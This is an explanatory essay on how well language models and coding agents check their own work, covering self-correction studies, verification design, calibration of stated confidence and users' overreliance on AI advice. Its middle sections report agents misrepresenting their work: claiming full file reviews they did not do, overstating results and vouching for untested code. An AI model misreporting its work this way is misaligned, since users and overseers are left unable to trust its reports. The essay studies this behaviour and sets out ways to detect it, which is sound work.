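To correct an answer, a model has to recognise that the answer is wrong, find the mistake and produce something better. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) cites two early studies, by Huang and colleagues (2024) and Stechly and colleagues (2024), as showing that models struggle to verify their own reasoning without outside feedback and often do worse after trying to correct it. Outside feedback helped much more, as when the plan checker VAL identified the errors in GPT-4's plans.

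Self-correction can lower a score even when the model is better than chance at spotting mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. The model rejects 12 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, then tries those 32 problems again. It solves only half of the 12 problems it had right before, so it loses 6 correct answers. The 20 it had wrong are harder, and it solves only a quarter of them, which adds 5. The total falls from 60 to 59. An exact checker avoids this loss because it never rejects a correct answer.

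Samanta and colleagues separated the ability to find a mistake from the ability to notice that there is one. In their method, the model writes its reasoning one numbered step at a time. An oracle, here a program with the answer key, checks whether the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the model rereads the steps and names the first faulty one. The harness then removes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

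The tests covered eight open models with 3 to 120 billion weights and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. With the oracle, the method raised scores by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Part of this improvement came from writing in separate steps, before any correction.

The oracle also makes the improvement look larger than a user could expect. It stops the process as soon as an answer is right, so the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, and every retry is another chance to succeed. Some of the questions were multiple choice. With four options and an oracle to reject a wrong first guess, someone guessing at random would find the right answer within two tries half the time.

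In a more informative comparison within the study, the researchers gave the same oracle to models that reasoned in continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. These models also improved, but their improvement was smaller and less consistent. Models identified the first mistake more accurately when the steps were separate, and the difference grew with model size. This is good evidence that models can find their own mistakes fairly well if they know there is one and their reasoning is easy to divide into steps.

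Without an oracle, the model has to judge whether its own answer is wrong. The method still produced a net improvement and did better than earlier self-correction methods, some of which made more answers wrong than they corrected. One reason may be that the model keeps an answer it judges to be wrong if it can't find a faulty step.

### Work without an answer key

All of these studies used questions with known answers. People who use agents for research or design usually have no answer key, and the model has to judge quality as well as correctness.

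The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The first round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble designing feasible experiments.

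In that round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of a kind that self-verification can miss. It ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Comparing the report with the data would not have revealed the mistake, because the runs did fail. The model needed to check whether its own set-up had caused the failures.

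The next round, in November, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Self-review may also fail because the model's criteria are wrong. In the first round, Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. If a model draws a crowded chart because it rates such charts highly, it may well prefer that chart to the simple one when it applies the same criteria in review, and more rounds of self-review won't correct those criteria. This preference would resemble the bias that Lu, Teehan and colleagues describe, but the model wouldn't need to recognise its own work.

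*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher who had discussed the proposals with a colleague scored one at least two points above the other and was strongly confident. A model has to identify which proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

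The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did detectably better than guessing, and the margin was slim. Its score could still be luck, because the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both formats.

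Baig and colleagues found two biases behind the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

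The test measures whether a model agrees with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The researchers spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and another four discussing it. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. So a low score shows that a model doesn't share experienced researchers' judgement in the cases where they are most certain, but not that it would choose worse research.

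Models can do much better when they see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

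The two tests differ in more than feedback. Sherburn's has a numerical score to improve, while Baig and colleagues' depends on human preferences. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested. Still, the contrast fits the results on self-correction. Running an experiment gives a model outside information that it can't get by rereading a proposal, when it has only its original judgement to rely on.

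### When the model also writes the test

A test can have the same weaknesses as a model's opinion, because the test compares the work with a statement of what is correct, and the model being tested often writes that statement too.

Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders over $100. An agent reads this as "$100 or more", writes the program that way, and adds a test that an order of exactly $100 ships free. The test passes, but this shows only that the program matches the agent's misreading. A human programmer can make the same mistake, which is one reason companies often have a different person write the tests.

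Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, classifies checks by where the condition comes from and what a pass guarantees. In the lowest class, the model declares its own work correct. The next class uses rules taken from the text of the problem, and the one above it uses independent evidence such as an answer key or a measurement. These checks can at best show that the submitted answers are right. Only a formal system can also show that no answers are missing, and only for problems it fully covers, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree.

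Checking an answer by substitution can miss other solutions. Yin's system gave the answer 2 to a mathematics problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and a check that substituted 2 into the problem accepted it. A program that solved the problem and compared the full set of solutions would have rejected the answer.

Formal proofs can have the same gap. Suppose a model tries to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but covers only the even numbers. Lean would reject this as a proof of the whole claim. But some systems have a model turn each step of its reasoning into a separate statement, which Lean checks individually. The statement about even numbers is true, so it passes, and no step checks whether the cases cover every number. Yin points to a system called Safe, in which Lean checks the proof of each step but a language model writes the statements and decides how to divide the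 problem into cases.

Yin also built a system in which a model divided mathematics problems into parts and an exact program checked the parts. The program had passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. The system failed mainly because of how the model divided the problems, which sometimes led the program to correctly answer the wrong question. This shows that an exact checker can't make up for a badly stated question. The problems were too easy to show whether such a checker can help, since the model alone made no mistakes for it to catch.

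Yin argues that a second language model does not count as independent evidence, because its errors are likely to resemble the first model's. This seems too strict as practical advice. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found gains from verifiers in other model families, so independence is a matter of degree. A second model is more useful if it receives the user's original request and writes its own tests. If it sees only the first model's version of the task, it may repeat any misreading in it.

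Even a crude check can help if its criterion comes from outside the model. In another of Yin's experiments, a model sometimes diagnosed fictional patients confidently without any laboratory results. A rule that checked for the missing information flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and raised no false alarms. Yin had adjusted the rule before counting, and there were only three overconfident diagnoses, so the rule's accuracy on new patients is unknown.

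## What agents report about their own work

After working on a login fault, an agent might report, "I ran the full test suite, the fault is gone, and I'm 90% sure." Each of these three claims needs different evidence. The record of the agent's tool calls shows whether it ran the tests. A user can check whether the fault is gone by trying to log in. A single task can't show whether the 90% is accurate, because a failed fix could be the one in ten that the agent allowed for. Checking it requires many tasks where the agent states 90%, to see whether it is right nine times out of ten.

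An agent may claim in its final report that it ran every test and that it fixed the fault, and each claim can be false while the other is true. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. An agent that skipped the tests but happened to fix the fault has therefore overclaimed if it reports running them, while one that ran every test and mistakenly reports a fix has not, because it did the work it reported and was wrong only about the result.

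### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming with a test called OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped the review. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240), and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519).

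Every commercial model tested can fit any one of the collections in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest collection takes up 76% of the smallest window, so the agents could have read each collection in full.

The coverage rule was lenient. A file counted as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Such a line in a search result was enough, but seeing only the file's name was not.

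Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. Only 366 of the resulting 1,140 runs (32.1%) touched every file.

In the other 774 runs, the agent falsely claimed that its review was complete 409 times, did not mention the gap 213 times and admitted it 152 times. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, as misleading. The last three columns of the table are percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

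| Model | Runs that touched every file | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
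| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models that read more were not reliably more honest about what they had skipped. Claude Fable 5 was the most likely to touch every file, but when it missed some, it still claimed a full review about three-quarters of the time.

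Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run of the proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it had not opened.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into the three groups. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, so the labels are consistent but could still be wrong. However, ordinary software had already determined which files each agent touched, and many of the claims are so plainly false that identifying them takes little judgement.

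### When selective reading is reasonable

An experienced reviewer who was asked for a one-page brief on 221 files might not read them all either. The reviewer could sensibly concentrate on the code that moves money and search the rest for known warning signs. On this view, a test that expects an agent to read every file penalises good practice.

Smyth and colleagues reply that their rule already allows for this. It counts a file as touched if a search returned even one line from it, and it never counts partial reading of a touched file as an overclaim. More importantly, an agent that skips files and says so is not misleading. In one run of the proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap".

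The reply is convincing for the 409 explicit claims, since no reading strategy justifies claiming to have read unopened files. It is weaker for the 213 omissions. In one security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra listed the areas it had covered and never claimed to have read every file. It had touched 75 of the 100 files, including all four with planted defects. A careful reader might not take that list as a claim of full coverage. Even with all omissions excluded, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of incomplete runs, or 36% of all runs.

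These percentages probably don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. The test also used only five tasks and predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the unread files concealed

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

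Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. An honest report is therefore not a sign of a good review, but it lets the reader know there is more to check.

When agents missed a defect, it was usually because they had not read the relevant lines. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when it had seen every line needed to identify it, compared with 1.8% when it had not. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

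Agents sometimes missed a defect in text they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without detecting the change, and then approved the proof. The model may have recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one it was given.

### Delegating the reading

Many coding agents can start subagents, which each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the Claude and GPT models on the same tasks another 1,200 times. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

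| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete runs that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents clearly improved the reviews. The total number of misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183. The percentage in the last row makes the reports seem less honest with subagents, but it covers only the incomplete runs, and there were far fewer of those. The number of runs that admitted a gap fell more steeply, from 66 to 12.

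One possible reason is that the main agent's only information about its subagents' work comes from their reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In a better run, Claude Fable 5 had six subagents read the payments service line by line, then checked each serious finding against the code itself. This run covered every file and found all four defects.

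Smyth and colleagues suspect that overclaiming stems from training. If graders see only the final report, training may reward reports that make the work look complete and penalise those that admit a gap. They did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI has blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and has since trained models on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

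### Reports from ordinary work

Agents also make many false reports in real coding sessions, though of a somewhat different kind. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

The researchers also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version.

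Only 13 of the 339 claims misdescribed the agent's own actions, which is the fault OverclaimBench measures. Such claims may still be common, because few users would notice that an agent had skipped 46 files, whereas they do notice when a feature is still broken.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, a much lower figure than Yang and colleagues report. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues count any claim the record does not support, including a wrong total in a list of files.

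An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined the final reports of coding agents that had to build or improve other agents. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without having run its final version. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure, but with so few reports, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

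### How sure is the agent?

An agent's stated confidence can be useful in two ways. It can be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right, and it can discriminate, meaning that it is higher for successes than for failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and states 35% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose which results to check. An agent that states 95% for every success and 90% for every failure discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

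In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both on 100 hard programming tasks. For each of three models, one agent attempted the task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after seeing the finished change. The second agent could read the code but not run it. In another version of the test, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before estimating.

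In the table, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Discrimination after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
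| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic about their finished work, and their estimates barely separated good work from bad. Surprisingly, estimates made before the work separated the two slightly better than reviews of the result did. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after), so the main evidence for this pattern is that all three models showed it.

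Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On one task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After reading a tidy change, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

Searching for bugs produced the best calibration. It reduced the average gap between confidence and results from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost per review. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that was meant to add a field to a program's output but failed. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the output code, saw that the code would still leave the field out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

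But a reviewer can become better calibrated without getting better at telling successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successes (11 points) as for failures (12 points). Subtracting a fixed number from every estimate would have had much the same effect. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures, which would be a real improvement, but these differences could be due to chance.

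Drops in confidence during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points), so a user who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended attempts that were going to succeed.

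These models are now several generations old. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested, though it describes the estimates as useful for ranking. A model's hidden states may be a better guide to whether it succeeded. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success more accurately from the hidden states of three small models than from their outputs. However, outsiders can't read the hidden states of most commercial models.

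### Confidence without results

Longer projects give an agent more chances to act on a mistaken belief about its progress. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the data, code and existing methods from five published AI research papers, but removed each paper's own method. The agents had to invent a method better than the existing ones. An agent using GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs.

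The transcripts show confidence rising without evidence. In an extra run on a reinforcement learning task, the agent wrote that returns (the score it was trying to raise) "should improve substantially", and later that its "Pipeline is in strong state". It made each statement after changing the code or launching a job, not after seeing a result. Its average return was about 17, while the best existing method scored 3,395.

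Agents also assumed that stalled jobs were still running. One agent, running in Claude Code, started a training job whose log stopped growing at 12:57. It checked the log at least six times that evening, the last time at 22:13, and noticed that the time stamp had not changed. It decided that the computer was probably buffering the output and kept waiting, but the job had crashed.

The agents' reports could also make a search look broader than it was. On one task, agents proposed methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, all of which combined the same kind of small add-on to a network with the same kind of penalty for changing important weights. More than 20 runs on that task followed this template. A list of methods tried is weak evidence of a broad search unless somebody checks how different the methods are.

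In the one successful run, the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work, habits that the failed runs lacked. It scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the method that the researchers had removed. One success is too few to show that these habits caused it, and GPT-5 is an old model by now.

### Training an agent to expect failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation. After each attempt, the training system scored every stated confidence *c* against the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

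reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This formula rewards honest estimates. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, it earns an average of 0.84 by stating 20% but only 0.35 by stating 90%. Hathidara tested four variants of this reward, each with an added term that affected how widely the estimates spread.

Calibration improved greatly, with the average gap between confidence and results falling from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this came from learning that failure was common, since the agent lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Discrimination in the first three steps rose more modestly, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

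Hathidara then separated two skills that this score combines: recognising that some tasks are harder than others, and recognising that the current attempt at a task is going worse than another attempt would. Training improved the first skill but brought no clear improvement in the second, which Hathidara tested by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In a second simulated environment, the agent did get somewhat better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, but only in the early steps.

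An agent trained this way could tell a user which tasks to give to someone else. It would be much less help in deciding whether to accept finished work, because that decision depends on the quality of the particular attempt rather than the difficulty of the task.

### Estimating coverage without the report

A user can estimate coverage without relying on the agent's account by checking the tool record, planting known defects or comparing two reviews.

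**Checking the tool record.** A short program can use the tool record to compare the files an agent opened with the files it was supposed to review. This comparison would have exposed every false claim of a complete review in OverclaimBench. Checking claims about results takes more interpretation. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra breaks a report into separate claims and looks for evidence of each in the tool record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

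The other two methods estimate how many defects the agent missed, which the record cannot show.

**Planting defects.** Suppose a user hides 20 known defects in a copy of a codebase, and the agent finds 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the agent has found about 60% of the real defects, so there are about 50 in total (30/0.6). Even if that assumption holds, 20 planted defects give only a rough estimate. The agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, and the total number of real defects anywhere from 38 to 78.

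The choice of planted defects matters even more. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reviewed medical manuscripts with 27 planted defects and found 11. It found five of the six errors in naming reporting guidelines but only one of the nine breaches of style rules. The estimated share of defects it finds would have been 83% if only the guideline errors had been planted, and 11% if only the style breaches had been.

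A planted defect must also be possible to find. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported each defect, and stopped reporting it once they had repaired it. For defects spread over several files, they also confirmed that the model needed all of those files to find the defect.

**Comparing two reviews.** Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate the number of defects. Suppose one review finds 40 defects, another finds 35, and 28 appear in both.

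| | Second review found it | Second review missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First review found it | 28 | 12 |
| First review missed it | 7 | Unknown |

The second review found 28 of the first review's 40 defects, or 70%. If it found 70% of all the defects, then its 35 are 70% of the total, which must be 50. In general,

estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in both = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

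Together the reviews found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different defects, so about three of the estimated 50 remain. Multiplying the 12 defects that only one review found by the 7 that only the other found, then dividing by the 28 that both found, gives the same estimate of the defects both missed, 12 × 7 / 28 = 3.

The formula divides by zero when the reviews have no defects in common. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Chapman's version gives 49.9 in this example, and 19 for reviews that find four and three defects with none in common.

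Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same defect. If the user misses three of the 28 matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 56.

### Why two reviews can miss the same defects

The calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, so that a defect the first review missed is no harder for the second to find. In practice, some defects are harder for every reviewer to find. Suppose a program has 100 defects, and each review finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each review then finds 50 defects. The two reviews have about 41 defects in common, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The overlap is large because both reviews found the same easy defects, so it doesn't show that the reviews were thorough.

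A complete blind spot is worse because it doesn't affect the counts. If the program in the earlier example had another 50 defects that neither review could detect, the counts would still be 40, 35 and 28, and the estimate would still be 50, although the true number would be 100.

This problem affects human reviewers too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared capture-recapture estimates with the known number of defects in real documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about estimates from two inspectors, but they used simulations and asked whether the estimate helps decide if a document needs another inspection, which is an easier question because a rough number can be good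 enough.

Two language models are probably less independent than two people, since different models often favour the same answers and accept mistakes that resemble their own. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted before the work began whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Models that share instructions can also miss the same faults. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a language model that graded conversations between customers and a food-ordering agent. In one batch, it caught two of the nine recurring problems people had found. It noticed faults within a single reply, such as the wrong language, but missed those that developed over several turns, such as confusion about what was in the customer's basket. Its scoring guide had no category for most of these faults,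 so a second model with the same guide would probably miss them too.

Planting defects can show whether two reviews tend to miss the same ones. If each review finds 10 of 20 planted defects and their misses are independent, about five should escape both. If nine escape both, the reviews are missing mostly the same defects, and the estimate from their real findings is too low. Having a person, a conventional analysis program or a model with different instructions do one of the reviews should reduce the overlap.

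It is safest to treat an estimate of undiscovered defects from two similar agents as a minimum. If the estimate is 30, there are probably at least that many, and another review is worthwhile. If it is three, the agents may have found nearly everything, or only nearly everything that agents of their kind can find.

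## How users come to overestimate agents

Users who don't plant defects or compare two reviews usually judge an agent's work from the agent's own account and their past experience with it. This can make them confident in an answer ("this roster is valid"), in their own judgement ("I would notice if it weren't") or in the agent's general ability ("it always finds every valid roster").

Experiments on AI advice mostly measure confidence in single answers. Trials with programmers measure how much people think AI speeds up their work, which is closer to a belief about general ability. There is little direct evidence on whether people think agents search thoroughly. The experiments suggest how people could come to believe this, but not how common the belief is.

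### Advice that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

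The table gives percentages of all questions. In the rows marked "money", a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
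| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they also gave fewer correct answers, so the AI's wrong advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average confidence was 29.6 and they were right 28% of the time, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they were right 10% of the time. The scale doesn't strictly measure probability, but a 66-point gap is too large to be explained by how people read the scale.

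News reports combined results from different experiments. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Each figure is correct, but they don't all come from the same group of people. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b, the accuracy figures pool results without money at stake, and the confidence figures come from experiment 2, where people without AI said "I don't know" only 17% of the time.

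Payments helped partly. In experiment 2, people asked for advice on 4.9 of six questions when paid, down from 5.4, and people with AI gave more correct answers in all three experiments that used payments. But they still answered far too often. The payments made answering worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. In experiment 4, people with AI were right 14% of the time and wrong 79% of the time, and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without AI.

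### What the design rules out

Recognising good answers can't explain why people's confidence rose, since the advice was nearly always wrong. Experiment 1b used stored answers, which rules out technical faults in the live model as the cause. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues also conclude that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This goes a little too far, because the participants had no way to know that the tool was unreliable on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest of the six questions but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to models like these could reasonably trust one with a film question and be misled because the questions were chosen to make it fail.

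The results therefore show that people defer to wrong advice, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where advice is often right. If a tool were right 90% of the time, a user with 76% confidence in its answers would be underestimating it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

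They also describe earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Those experiments didn't measure how often people declined to answer.

### Longer explanations

People may treat a longer explanation as a sign of a better answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even though the answers were no more accurate.

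The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the probability the model internally assigned to each answer. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Saying "I'm not sure" therefore helps readers if it is based on a good estimate. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, coding agents' stated confidence in their finished work was a poor guide to whether it was correct, so rewording a report to match that confidence would help much less.

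These experiments used short questions with known answers and did not test coding agents' final reports. Those reports are also fluent, and often long, so they may well have a similar effect.

### Perceived and measured speed

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them, even in familiar work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for the evaluation nonprofit METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

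Tasks in the trial took developers 19% longer with AI. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers did the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. One reason may be that each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Most people who use AI at work are in the same position.

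The slowdown itself is out of date. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speed-up, though METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI. The original result still shows that feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster, but the size of the error may differ with today's tools.

Delegation may also weaken a user's ability to check the work. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A user who understands less of a program is less likely to notice what an agent has missed. The trial measured comprehension, so the effect on later checking is an inference.

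### From single answers to a general belief

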